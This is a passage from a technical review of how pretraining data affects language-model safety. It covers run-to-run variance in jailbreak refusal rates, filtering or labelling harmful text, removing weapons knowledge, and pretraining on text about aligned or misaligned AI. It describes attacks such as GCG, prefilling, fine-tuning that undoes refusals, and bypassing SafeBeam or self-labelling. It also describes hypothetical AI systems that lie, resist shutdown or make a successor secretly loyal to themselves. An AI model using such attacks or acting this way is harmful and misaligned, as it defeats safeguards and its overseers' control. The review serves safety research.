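Because 20 responses give only a rough estimate of each rate, even two copies of one model would not correlate perfectly. Chang and colleagues corrected for this with

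$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{\rho_a\,\rho_b}}$$

where $r$ is the measured correlation and $\rho_a$ and $\rho_b$ are the two models' reliabilities. A model's reliability is the correlation between the rates from two halves of its own responses, adjusted upwards to allow for all 20. For example, a measured correlation of 0.930 with reliabilities of 0.945 becomes 0.984.

| What two models share | Average corrected correlation |
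|---|---|
| Data recipe and pretraining run | 0.984 |
| Data recipe only | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

A new pretraining run lowered the correlation by 0.173, and a new recipe lowered it by only another 0.032. The order in the table held for all 25 recipes. For one recipe, Chang and colleagues also found the drop between runs in models of 150 million and 300 million parameters. To check the judge, two of them labelled 1,200 responses from four models by hand. With their labels, the correlation was again higher for models from the same run than for models from different runs, by 0.156 (95 per cent interval 0.036 to 0.294, without the correction).

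An attack that works best on one checkpoint may not work best on a retrained copy. The most effective of 91 jailbreak templates stayed the most effective in 67 per cent of pairs of models after a new post-training seed, but in only 27 per cent after a new pretraining run. When one template led another by 10 to 20 points on one model, a second run of the same recipe reversed the order a quarter of the time.

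Pretraining models from the same seed makes them only slightly more alike than using different seeds. Chang and colleagues pretrained one model twice more from its original seed. After post-training, models from these same-seed runs correlated at 0.844, compared with 0.814 for models from different seeds. In a separate test, runs from one seed had different weights after the first training step, because GPUs do not always perform additions in the same order. These small rounding differences then grow. Giving a treated model and its control the same pretraining seed therefore leaves most of the chance difference in where they fail.

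### Why data affects how often a model fails more than where

Correlation ignores a model's overall failure rate. This example uses invented non-refusal rates for three prompts.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20% | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Model B | 30% | 60% | 90% | 60% |
| Model C | 50% | 20% | 80% | 50% |

A and B correlate perfectly, although B fails more often. A and C fail equally often, but correlate at only 0.5. In the 150 models, changing the recipe mostly raised or lowered failure rates across many prompts, like the step from A to B. A new pretraining run was more like the step from A to C, because it raised the rates on some prompts and lowered them on others. Many of these changes cancel in an average over thousands of prompts, while a general shift from the recipe remains.

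Chang and colleagues split the variance in the models' average non-refusal rates into three parts, though the 95 per cent intervals (in brackets) are wide. The data recipe accounted for 49 per cent (12 to 70), the pretraining run for 32 per cent (16 to 59) and the post-training seed for 19 per cent (11 to 37).

Changing the pretraining text has a weak effect on where models fail when post-training stays the same. But when Chang and colleagues replaced the safety examples in SFT with others from public datasets, the average non-refusal rate for the main recipe fell from 49 to 25 per cent. Models from the same pretraining run but with different safety data correlated at 0.558, compared with 0.811 for two runs with the same safety data. Almost all of the mismatch was on prompts from WildJailbreak, whose training examples were among those removed.

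### How much of a measured difference is chance

Suppose a researcher compares two recipes, using $n_B$ pretraining runs of each and $n_P$ post-training seeds for each run. Write $V_R$, $V_B$ and $V_P$ for the variance shares of the recipe, the pretraining run and the post-training seed. The share of the variance in the measured difference that comes from chance is

$$\text{chance share} = \frac{V_B/n_B + V_P/(n_B n_P)}{V_R + V_B/n_B + V_P/(n_B n_P)}$$

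Both recipes contribute the same amount of variance, so a factor of 2 cancels. With one model per recipe, chance accounts for 0.32 + 0.19 = 0.51 of the variance, or about half. With three pretraining runs per recipe and two post-training seeds per run, the chance variance falls to 0.32/3 + 0.19/6 = 0.138, and its share of the total falls to 0.138/(0.49 + 0.138) = 0.22, or about a fifth.

The result depends heavily on the judge. When Qwen3Guard replaced WildGuard, the three variance shares became 23, 49 and 28 per cent. The table shows the formula's results for both sets of shares.

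| Models per recipe | Chance share, WildGuard | Chance share, Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|
| One run, one post-training seed | 51% | 77% |
| One run, unlimited post-training seeds | 40% | 68% |
| Three runs, one post-training seed each | 26% | 53% |
| Three runs, two post-training seeds each | 22% | 48% |

Repeating only the post-training leaves most of the problem unsolved, though it takes much less compute. Chang and colleagues used about 30 hours of H200 time to post-train a 1-billion-parameter model and about 745 to pretrain one.

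Testing on more prompts does not replace a second training run, because in the same data most of the uncertainty comes from variation between runs. On WildGuard's scale, the standard deviation was 2.7 points between pretraining runs of one recipe and 2.1 points between post-training seeds. A single model's average therefore estimates its recipe's average with a standard error of 3.4 points, and the difference between two such models has a standard error of 4.9 points. Response sampling contributes a standard error of only about 0.15 points per model, and the choice of prompts contributes about 0.4 points to the difference if both models answer the same 3,212 prompts. Doubling the number of prompts would reduce that 0.4 to 0.3 but would not change the 4.9 points from training variation.

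With one model per recipe, the measured difference between two recipes falls within about 9.5 points of the true difference 95 per cent of the time. Using six models per recipe, from three runs with two post-training seeds each, narrows that margin to about 5 points. Chang and colleagues also found that comparing one model from each of two recipes ranked the recipes in the opposite order from their six-model averages 23 per cent of the time. This rate was 45 per cent for recipes less than a point apart and under 1 per cent for those at least 8 points apart.

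These calculations assume that the effects add up, that runs are independent and that chance variation is equally large for every recipe. They are also based on ordinary web corpora, none designed to change safety. A strong safety intervention could produce a much larger difference than the one between two web recipes, and chance would then account for a smaller share of it. The percentage points are based on ratings from WildGuard, which overcounts failures. It put the average non-refusal rate at 53 per cent, and correcting it with human labels gave 28 per cent. The figures also do not apply to every measure. On harmless prompts, the pretraining run accounted for 72 per cent of the variance and the recipe for only 12 per cent, so a study of over-refusal needs more runs.

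An intervention can also change how much results vary by chance. *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports five training runs of an image generator on data containing 1.21 per cent unsafe images and five on data containing none. The standard deviation of the unsafe output rate was 0.65 percentage points with the unsafe images and 2.68 without them. A researcher who repeated only the training with unsafe images would have badly underestimated the uncertainty in the comparison.

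### Error bars, paired designs and advance predictions

Researchers often calculate error bars with a bootstrap. They draw a new set of prompts at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and recalculate the result. They do this a thousand or more times, and the error bar covers the middle 95 per cent of the results. If they resample only prompts, the error bar shows how much the result might change with other prompts, but not how much it might change if the models were trained again.

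A result's estimated uncertainty can be much larger when it is calculated by varying the models instead of the prompts. Chang and colleagues tested whether two pretraining runs with the same initial weights fail on more of the same prompts than two runs that share neither initial weights nor data order. The difference in correlation was −0.001, with an interval of −0.008 to 0.007 from resampling prompts. Leaving out one base model at a time instead gave a standard error of 0.051, more than ten times the standard error implied by the prompt interval.

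Several measurements of one trained model also do not count as several training runs. *No Safe Dose* gives intervals of 16.7 to 18.8 per cent unsafe images for the clean data and 21.5 to 22.1 per cent for the other data. These widths match what 25 independent measurements would give, but each condition had five trained models, with five sets of images from each. Calculating the intervals from the five models would widen the first considerably, though probably not enough to make the two overlap.

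Comparing training methods requires repeated runs of each one. *HARC* (2026) reports results from three seeds for its own safety-training method but only one for each competing method that involves training, so a competitor may have ranked lower because of an unlucky run.

In a paired design, the researcher matches each treated model with its own control and analyses the difference within each pair. The easiest way to pair models is to give both the same prompts. This roughly halves the prompt error in the 150-model data, because prompts that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other. Training both models from a shared checkpoint, as Lu and colleagues did with three seeds in their final-window experiment, removes the differences that arise before that point.

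Suppose three pairs from separate pretraining runs show improvements of 6, 8 and 10 points. The mean is 8 and the standard deviation is 2, so the standard error is 2/√3, or about 1.15. With three pairs, a 95 per cent confidence interval extends 4.3 standard errors either side of the mean, from about 3 to 13 points. Three pairs can therefore be enough to show that an intervention helps, while leaving the size of the benefit very uncertain.

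Fixing predictions and measures in advance helps prevent researchers from choosing a favourable measure after seeing the results. On the same jailbreak responses, the data recipe accounted for 23 per cent of the variance with Qwen3Guard's refusal label and 64 per cent with WildGuard's harmfulness label, so a researcher who chose the measure afterwards could argue that data matters little or that it matters most. Chang and colleagues recorded their main measure, predictions and decision rules before each experiment. Several predictions failed, including that the data recipe would affect which prompts succeed at least as much as the pretraining run does. They also overrode a rule to stop if their post-training did not closely match an earlier public model, and reported this with their reasons.

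### What one run per condition can show

Many pretraining studies, including that of Tice and colleagues, have only one run per condition. With enough prompts, such a study can show that two checkpoints behave differently. Attributing the difference to the intervention also requires a reason to think that retraining alone would not produce so large a gap. The 150-model data give a rough estimate of the variation from retraining, at least for jailbreak refusals in 1-billion-parameter models. By that estimate, a 25-point difference is about five standard errors and very unlikely to be chance, while a 4-point difference is less than one standard error. Nobody has measured this variation for larger models or for most tests of misaligned behaviour, so the estimate is less reliable there.

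A trend across several separately trained models can strengthen the evidence that an intervention affects safety. If the intervention has no effect, the safety scores of five models trained with increasing amounts of it have only a 1 in 120 chance of falling in the predicted order. Better scores on five benchmarks are much weaker evidence when they all come from the same pair of models, because one unusual training run can affect all five scores.

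Comparing two single models still cannot reliably detect small effects. Suppose an intervention truly lowers the failure rate by 5 percentage points, and the difference between the two models has a standard error of 4.9 points. About 15 per cent of such studies would find the treated model worse than its control. Only about 18 per cent would find an improvement above 9.5 points, the usual threshold for statistical significance, and all of those would report at least 1.9 times the true effect.

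## Models pretrained with harmful text removed, rewritten or labelled

Two studies from 2023 shaped later work on pretraining text and safety. In one of them, *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues scored pretraining text by how well it matched human preferences and marked it with special tokens according to the score. They then prompted the models with the tokens for higher-scoring text. These models had roughly 100 million parameters and produced less toxic text than models given ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning.

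In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) removed text instead of marking it. They pretrained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters, most of them on a corpus changed in one respect, then fine-tuned them all on the same tasks. To filter for toxicity, they removed every document whose Perspective API score (from 0 to 1) was above a threshold. They also trained one model without the least toxic documents. The table gives their results for C4, a large corpus of web pages.

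| Documents removed | Share of corpus kept | Average change in question-answering score |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity above 0.95 | 98% | +0.2% |
| Toxicity above 0.9 | 95% | −0.7% |
| Toxicity above 0.7 | 86% | −1.2% |
| Toxicity above 0.5 | 76% | −2.0% |
| Toxicity above 0.3 | 61% | −2.7% |
| Toxicity below 0.06 | 92% | +1.7% |

Heavier toxicity filtering reduced toxic output, but it also made the models worse at recognising toxicity in other people's text. On every dataset, the model that detected toxicity best was pretrained on the corpus with its least toxic documents removed. Longpre and colleagues concede that the loss in question answering may come partly from the smaller corpus. Corpus size can't be the whole explanation, because a quality filter that removed 9 per cent of C4 raised the question-answering score by 2.5 per cent. The quality filter also made output more toxic. High-quality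 text can still be toxic; books, for example, rate highly for quality but contain a lot of profanity.

Together, the two studies supported the view that toxic text in the corpus leads to toxic output, that removing it makes the model lose some knowledge, and that labelling it might avoid that loss. Neither study tested whether an assistant refuses harmful requests.

### How filtering, rewriting and labelling work

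In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) removed, rewrote and labelled harmful text in one web corpus, basing all three operations on a harm score. GPT-4o-mini rated a sample of pages from 0 (safe) to 5, with a short reason for each rating, and the researchers fine-tuned a small classifier on 10,000 of these examples. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model also scored pages, using the same written instructions as GPT-4o-mini. Every page received the higher of the two scores, so it counted as safe only if both scorers rated it safe. This rule catches more harmful pages than either scorer alone, but also flags more harmless ones.

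Filtering keeps the pages with a score of 0 and discards the rest.

Rewriting keeps a page's subject but changes how the page treats it. Llama 3.1 8B rewrote pages with scores of 1 to 3 in one of twelve styles, such as a podcast or a classroom lecture. One original was a bare web listing for a postcard of a lynching in Minnesota. In the new version, a child asks a parent about the picture, and the parent explains what lynching was and why it was wrong. The researchers turned pages with scores of 4 or 5 into dialogues in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other declines and explains why. They then had Llama turn these dialogues into articles, which they call moral education. The rewritten web pages alone came to more than 100 billion tokens.

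Labelling keeps harmful text in the training data but marks it. Maini and colleagues inserted a special token, meaning "potentially unsafe content", at random positions in unsafe passages, amounting to 5 per cent of each passage's length. They never inserted it in safe text. The model therefore learns to give the token a higher probability in harmful text, and that probability works as a built-in harm detector.

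Their decoding method, SafeBeam, uses this detector while the model writes. Ordinary beam search keeps several partial answers and extends the most probable ones. SafeBeam first calculates how likely the warning token is to follow each candidate, and discards the half most likely to be followed by it. Suppose four candidates have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the warning token has probabilities of 0.30, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.20 after them. SafeBeam drops the first and last, which leaves the second as the most probable candidate.

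Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, that a model trained on labelled text still acquires the harmful knowledge, so a jailbreak may bring it out. The same applies to any rewriting that keeps the dangerous facts.

### Safety Pretraining before and after benign fine-tuning

Maini and colleagues trained 1.7-billion-parameter models with and without these changes and gave them all the same kind of instruction tuning, which included refusals of harmful requests. Fine-tuning on harmless data often weakens refusals, so they then fine-tuned each model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, to see which models would still refuse. The table gives the attack success rates they report for each stage.

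| Stage | Ordinary pretraining | Safety pretraining | Safety pretraining with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44.1% | 28.8% | 11.6% |
| After instruction tuning | 1.6% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| After maths fine-tuning | 38.8% | 23.0% | 8.3% |

Instruction tuning brought every model close to zero, so a researcher who looked only at the middle row would conclude that pretraining hardly matters. After training on the maths problems, however, the control was almost back where it started. The safety-pretrained model also became less safe, but it ended 15.8 points lower than the control.

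The paper's headline result, a fall from 38.8 to about 8 per cent, combines the effects of two changes. Just under half of the fall comes from SafeBeam, a different way of generating text. An attacker who has the weights can avoid SafeBeam by decoding in the ordinary way, so for that attacker the relevant fall is from 38.8 to 23.0 per cent.

Maini and colleagues also added the changes one at a time and measured each model after the maths fine-tuning.

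| Pretraining text | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Plus rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| Plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| Plus moral education | 20.0% (text) or 23.0% (chart) |

The second row is surprising because removing every page with any sign of harm made the model slightly less safe. The proposed explanation is that a model trained without unsafe material has no chance to learn how to respond to it. That may be right, but the change is only 5 points, and in the 150 models of Chang and colleagues, the difference between two single models had a standard error of 4.9 points. This comparison is rough because the tests and models differ. On this evidence alone, it is safer to conclude that filtering failed to help than that it did harm.

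The fall of about 20 points from the second row to the last is much harder to attribute to chance, but its cause is less clear. The paper credits moral education with the largest gain, yet on either figure for the last row it contributed less than the refusal dialogues, which cut the rate by 8.5 points. The dialogues are refusal training moved to an earlier stage. The control was trained on refusals only during instruction tuning, so the treated model was trained on far more of them in total. A control with equally many refusals in post-training would show whether the stage matters or only the quantity.

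The same problem affects the comparison of labels. After maths fine-tuning, models given the warning token in pretraining had an attack success rate of about 8 per cent, against about 30 per cent for models given the token only during instruction tuning. The gap can't be credited to the label alone, because the first group had the full recipe, including rewritten pages and refusals, while the second had ordinary pretraining.

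Maini and colleagues found no loss on general benchmarks. On 300 harmless requests about sensitive topics, the safety-pretrained model gave helpful answers more often than the control, although they mention "modest impacts on helpfulness via over-refusal" in the paper's introduction.

### Toxic text that makes toxicity easier to remove

If models need some exposure to harmful material, raw toxic text might work as well as a careful rewrite. In the 4chan experiment by Li and colleagues, base models became more toxic with more 4chan text, but steering their activations worked better on models trained on some of it. The researchers also tested other treatments, including the two most common forms of post-training. This table compares models trained with no 4chan text and models trained with 10 per cent, using toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts.

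| Later treatment | Toxigen, none | Toxigen, 10% | RealToxicityPrompts, none | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| SFT | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |

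The models pretrained with 4chan text are less toxic in every row except the first. With SFT the difference is about 2 points and could easily be chance, given two seeds per mixture. With DPO it is 11 points on one set and nearly 17 on the other, even though the general preference data did not target toxicity. So the reversal also occurs with DPO, not only with steering.

Strong steering also makes the model worse at predicting ordinary text, which Li and colleagues measured by the loss on web pages. Under strong steering, the loss was 2.88 for the model trained without 4chan text and 3.23 for the model trained with it, so the last row of the table compares models with different losses. At a similar loss, the 4chan model's advantage depends on the test. With medium steering, its loss was 2.85 and its toxicity score on Toxigen was 8.2, much lower than the clean model's 19.8 under strong steering.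 On RealToxicityPrompts it had no advantage, scoring 14.3 against the clean model's 13.3.

Why should toxic text help at all? Li and colleagues start from the idea that a network represents each feature of a text as a direction in its activations. It has more features than dimensions, so some directions must overlap. They measure the overlap, or entanglement, of feature $i$ as

$$E_i = \max_{j \neq i} \lvert v_i \cdot v_j \rvert$$

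where $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, scaled to length 1. A value of 0 means that no other feature shares any part of its direction, and a value of 1 means that one of them shares it completely. If toxicity overlaps heavily with, say, informal language, then pushing activations away from toxicity also damages informal language.

To test whether rare features overlap more, the researchers trained tiny transformers with 4 dimensions on sequences containing 12 features, ten times for each data mixture. When one group of features was rare, its overlap was high, and it fell towards that of the others as the researchers added examples. The evidence from the 1-billion-parameter models is more modest. Linear classifiers trained on the activations of single attention heads detected toxicity only slightly better, on average, in a model trained with 25 per cent 4chan text than in one trained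 with none. However, the 4chan model had more heads with very high accuracy, and steering uses only the best 30 heads.

Li and colleagues also tested jailbreaks with GCG, an attack that searches for a string of tokens that makes the model more likely to comply. Across 200 harmful requests, the attack succeeded 80 per cent of the time against the clean model and 82 per cent against the model pretrained with 10 per cent toxic text. Strong steering cut these rates to 46 and 38.5 per cent. The 95 per cent interval for the 7.5-point difference between the steered models runs from about −2 to 17 points, so the claim that toxic pretraining makes models more resistant to attack is still unproven.

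The finding fits Longpre and colleagues' earlier result that models trained on filtered data recognise toxicity less well. A treatment that finds toxicity inside the model, or ranks answers by it, has less information to use when the model barely represents toxicity. But the study measured rude and hateful text, its training runs were short, and even 10 per cent 4chan text is far more than a developer would include by accident. The paper says that practitioners would have to find the right amount by experiment.

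### Removing dangerous knowledge

Filtering can also be used to keep a model from learning certain facts. If a user simply asks for harmful instructions, a model trained to refuse and a model that never learned them will both fail to provide them. An attack that overcomes the refusal can get the instructions from the model that knows them, but not from the one that never learned them.

| Situation | Model that lacks the knowledge | Model that knows and refuses |
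|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | Wrong or empty answer | Refusal |
| After fine-tuning on unrelated text | Still no useful answer | Often a harmful answer |
| After fine-tuning on dangerous text | Learns slowly | Gives in quickly |
| With the facts supplied in the prompt | Can use them | Can still refuse |

O'Brien and colleagues tested most of these cases with their 6.9-billion-parameter models. They used Llama 3.3 70B to compile a list of blocked terms from 24,453 scientific papers on dual-use biology. The stronger filter removed every document containing two or more of the terms. The weaker filter differed only in the final 50 billion tokens, where a second classifier kept flagged documents that were merely about biology. Running the classifier took less than 1 per cent of the compute used to train a model.

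The researchers measured knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test that experts wrote as a harmless proxy for knowledge that could help with biological weapons. Some questions can be guessed from the options alone, so the researchers also used a version in which the model has to assign a high probability to the right answer without seeing the options. The filtered models scored at chance on that version, and their general knowledge did not measurably decline.

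They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on up to 300 million tokens of the biology papers, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this better than models protected by circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's activations when a forbidden subject comes up. Earlier post-training defences had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge. By contrast, fine-tuning on maths problems raised the attack success rate against Maini and colleagues' control from 1.6 to 38.8 per cent.

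Filtered models can still use harmful information that is supplied to them. O'Brien and colleagues wrote another 1,000 questions and gave the models the abstract of a paper that contained each answer, much as a search tool might. The filtered models then answered well. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied documents together. Fine-tuning on 300 million tokens also takes fairly little compute. The researchers argue that the main obstacle for an attacker is getting good training data, since the WMDP materials cost over $200,000 to make, but they have not measured how much data an attacker would need.

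Chen and colleagues did a similar experiment at Anthropic with information on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They drew the filtered corpus from a larger pool, so that it had as many documents as the control's. Accuracy on harmful multiple-choice questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Guessing gives 25 per cent, so they express the change as a share of the accuracy above guessing:

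$$1 - \frac{30.8 - 25}{33.7 - 25} = 0.33$$

The "33 per cent relative reduction" is thus a drop of 2.9 percentage points. This is well outside the stated uncertainty of 0.4 points on each figure, but the control model had little harmful knowledge to remove. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately trained their unfiltered model until it reached 50 per cent on WMDP-Bio, which left more room to see an effect. Chen and colleagues found no significant loss on harmless tests at the threshold they chose, but they did not test whether fine-tuning restores the harmful knowledge.

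Their comparison of classifiers shows that a filter's score on test documents may not predict its effect on a trained model. On machine-written test documents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions had the highest F1 score, 0.96, compared with 0.94 for a small fine-tuned model. Claude was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so they used it as a second check on documents that the small model had flagged. Training on the resulting corpus slightly increased harmful knowledge, whereas filtering with the small model alone reduced it. Real web pages evidently differ from the synthetic ones, so the only reliable way to test a filter is to train a model on the documents it leaves in.

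Both studies removed whole documents, which can discard a long textbook chapter because of a single dangerous paragraph. Rathi and Radford (2026) instead filter individual tokens. One method leaves the flagged tokens out of the loss, so the model learns from the rest of the chapter without being trained to predict the dangerous part. In principle, token filtering preserves more useful science for the same loss of harmful knowledge, but it needs a more precise classifier that can find the exact words to filter.

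### When the changes should begin

Maini and colleagues changed the data from the first token of pretraining. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested whether a later start works better. The team, which included several of the same researchers, used the same data and 1.7-billion-parameter design, with 600 billion tokens of training. For three models, the researchers added the rewritten pages and refusals to the safe pages after 0, 20 or 60 per cent of the tokens. A fourth model trained only on safe pages throughout. They ran the experiment with and without warning tokens.

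The safest starting point depended on how the model generated text. Ordinary sampling here means top-k sampling, which picks each token at random from the 10 most probable.

| Test | Safest start with ordinary sampling | Safest start with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After maths fine-tuning | About 20% | 0% |
| GCG attack | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

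SafeBeam relies on the warning token, and an early start gives the model more practice at predicting it. Consistent with this, a linear classifier separated safe from unsafe text best in the model that had seen warning tokens from the beginning. The GCG result doesn't fit this explanation, and Sam and colleagues call it surprising. To explain the results with ordinary sampling, they hypothesize that a model may learn safety more deeply once it has a grasp of language and the world, but they did not test this.

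Starting later also means training on fewer tokens of rewritten text and refusals. Sam and colleagues argue that the number of these tokens can't explain everything, because safety did not rise steadily with it. Their argument would be stronger if they had repeated each training run. Their error bars for attack success come from five samples of responses, so they don't measure variation between training runs, and a dip in the middle of four unrepeated runs can arise by chance.

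Among base models with ordinary sampling, the one trained only on safe pages was the least safe. Unlike the others, it had seen almost no harmful subjects in any form, and no refusals or warnings. The usual explanation is that, having seen so little about harmful subjects, the model didn't recognise harm and so continued harmful passages as fluently as any others. The lack of refusals and warnings may matter just as much, because the three other models all ended their pretraining on text full of refusals, and in Lu and colleagues' experiment safety text protected refusals only when it came last. Separating the two explanations would require a model trained on safe pages and refusals, but no rewritten pages.

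The safe-only model also did worse on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, scoring 6.0 per cent against 12.7 per cent for the model with rewritten pages from the start. The model that switched at 60 per cent scored 5.8 per cent. Many pages with a low but non-zero harm score are history, medicine or news, and a model that is never trained on them, or is trained on them only late, misses the facts they contain. Models with earlier interventions didn't refuse more harmless requests under ordinary sampling, but refused slightly more with SafeBeam.

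### Unsafe answers learned from safe text

A clean corpus may also fail to produce a safe model because the model can infer what the corpus leaves out. To show this, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, built an artificial world with invented drugs, some of which cause harmful outcomes. A statement that drug B leads to heart failure counts as safe, because a patient may need to know about side effects. The reverse statement, that heart failure can be caused by drug B, contains the same fact but counts as unsafe, because it answers the question of how to hurt someone.

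They trained models of 135 million parameters on about 2.5 billion tokens from this world, with different treatments of the unsafe statements. All the models refused direct harmful requests after SFT. The table shows how often two attacks got a harmful answer anyway. In the prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer.

| Treatment of the pretraining text | Prefilling attack | After harmless fine-tuning |
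|---|---|---|
| Remove unsafe statements | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Rewrite them as warnings | 43.0% | 62.0% |
| Remove every mention of a harmful outcome | Near 0% | Near 0% |
| Remove unsafe statements and add safety reflections | 7.6% | 2.2% |

The model in the first row was not trained on statements that a harmful outcome can be produced by a particular drug. It inferred this by reversing the side-effect statements. Removing those statements as well prevented the inference, but accuracy on safe questions fell from 73.5 to 53.9 per cent.

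Rewriting harmful text did worse than removing it in the artificial world, but better in *Safety Pretraining*. The two results are compatible if the harm in the artificial world lies in a specific fact, because a warning that repeats the fact still teaches it. The web experiments mostly tested whether the model would comply with harmful requests, and warnings and refusals are examples of not complying.

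The last row is the researchers' own method, Safety Reflection Pretraining. They split each document into segments of up to about 100 words and used a small classifier to label each one "safe" or "unsafe" with a category. They inserted the label after the segment, and after an "unsafe" label they also inserted the token that ends a text. The model thus learns to label its own output at regular intervals and to stop after an "unsafe" label. The method works with ordinary decoding because the model writes the labels as part of its text, whereas Maini and colleagues' warning token has no effect without a special decoding method.

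Li, Tang and colleagues also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model this way on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages. They compared it with a control that had ordinary pretraining and the same safety examples in SFT. The model gave harmful answers less often than the control under prefilling and GCG attacks and after both harmless and harmful fine-tuning, and it classified unsafe text more accurately. It also did better under prefilling and GCG than SafeLM, which Maini and colleagues released, but SafeLM's pretraining and post-training differ in several other ways.

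The comparison with the control is closer, though it changes both pretraining and SFT, because the SFT responses need the same inserted verdicts. The method is also designed for companies that keep their weights private. A person with the weights could replace each "unsafe" verdict with "safe" as the model writes it.

### When filtering helps and when it backfires

O'Brien and colleagues tried to explain why their filtering succeeded when training on only safe text had given disappointing results. They attacked several of Maini and colleagues' models and found that a filtered model was not consistently harder to fine-tune into harmful behaviour than an unfiltered one. A prompt with several examples of harmful answers also got past the filtered model's refusals. They suggest that filtering works for knowledge, which is precise and comes from a small set of documents, but fails for propensities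 such as toxicity or willingness to help with harm. A model can learn to comply with requests from any text in which a question gets an answer.

This is still a conjecture, since no experiment described here removed a body of knowledge and a propensity from the same corpus and compared the results. It accounts for most of the evidence, but it needs amending because models in the artificial drug world could infer the removed knowledge from the remaining text. The strong filter of O'Brien and colleagues may have avoided this problem because it removed 8 per cent of all documents, including a lot of harmless biology, and with them much of the material from which a model could have rebuilt the dangerous knowledge. A general-purpose corpus can lose that much biology without an obvious drop in the model's average scores, but the loss might be noticeable in a model sold to biologists.

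A developer who publishes weights and worries about weapons has good reason to filter broadly. Strict toxicity filtering makes the base model less toxic, but it may weaken the later training stages meant to reduce toxicity further, DPO in particular. On present evidence, the worst choice is to delete everything questionable and replace it with nothing, though even then the measured harm is small or rests on single runs. Text about AI systems that misbehave is harder to decide on, because it might teach a model both how to misbehave and the inclination to do so. Chen and colleagues propose filtering it out, while Tice and colleagues, who instead add text about well-behaved systems, doubt that such filtering is necessary.

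## Models pretrained on text about how AI systems behave

Text about misbehaving AI systems is a special case because the finished model is itself an AI system. A language model learns what different kinds of speaker tend to say and do, because this helps it predict the next word. Its training text includes many descriptions of AI systems, from HAL 9000, the computer that kills most of its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, to technical papers on deceptive models. Developers later tell the model that it is an AI assistant. If the AI systems in the training text mostly lie and resist shutdown, the model may do the same, because those behaviours are likely continuations of a text about an AI assistant.

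Tice and colleagues call this self-fulfilling misalignment, a term they take from a 2025 essay by Alex Turner. If the hypothesis is right, text about well-behaved systems should also make a model behave better. Tice and colleagues use "alignment prior" for the mix of aligned and misaligned behaviour that a base model produces when a prompt casts it in a role such as "AI assistant". They ask whether the pretraining corpus shapes that mix, and whether the effect persists after post-training.

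### Removing and adding text about AI systems

Tice and colleagues compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters each. They trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining text, which included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions to prepare them for the test format. For one model, they left the web text unfiltered. For another, they used a keyword list to remove nearly all discussion of AI. The list flagged any document that contained terms such as "OpenAI", "Skynet" or "large language model", or that paired a word like "robot" with a word like "dangerous". They removed 9.3 per cent of the pretraining text and 7.9 per cent of the midtraining text this way, and replaced it with repeats of other documents.

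The last two models were trained on the unfiltered text plus about 1 per cent of synthetic documents, which imitate news reports, research papers, lectures, textbook chapters and film summaries. In one model's documents, AI systems in high-stakes situations take the misaligned action, while in the other's they take the aligned action, often after considering the alternative.

The test has 4,174 questions, which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote from texts about AI safety. In one question, an AI system designing its successor can make the successor faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the system's own goals. For each of the 2,671 questions based on articles, essays and podcasts, language models wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI system in a similar situation makes the aligned choice, and about 2,800 in which it makes the misaligned choice. The other 1,503 questions come from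 a textbook and have no matching documents. The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices by the base models, averaged over eight versions of each prompt.

| Text about AI systems in the corpus | Questions with matching documents | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7 | 39.6 |
| Filtered out | 30.9 | 21.7 |
| Misalignment documents added | 50.8 | 40.1 |
| Alignment documents added | 9.2 | 5.9 |

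Adding alignment documents had by far the largest effect, and it was just as strong on the held-out questions. The misalignment documents raised the rate by only 6 points on the matched questions and had no effect on the held-out ones. If the 4.9-point standard error from Chang and colleagues' models is roughly right for these questions, the 6-point increase could easily be due to chance, but the 36-point effect of the alignment documents could not.

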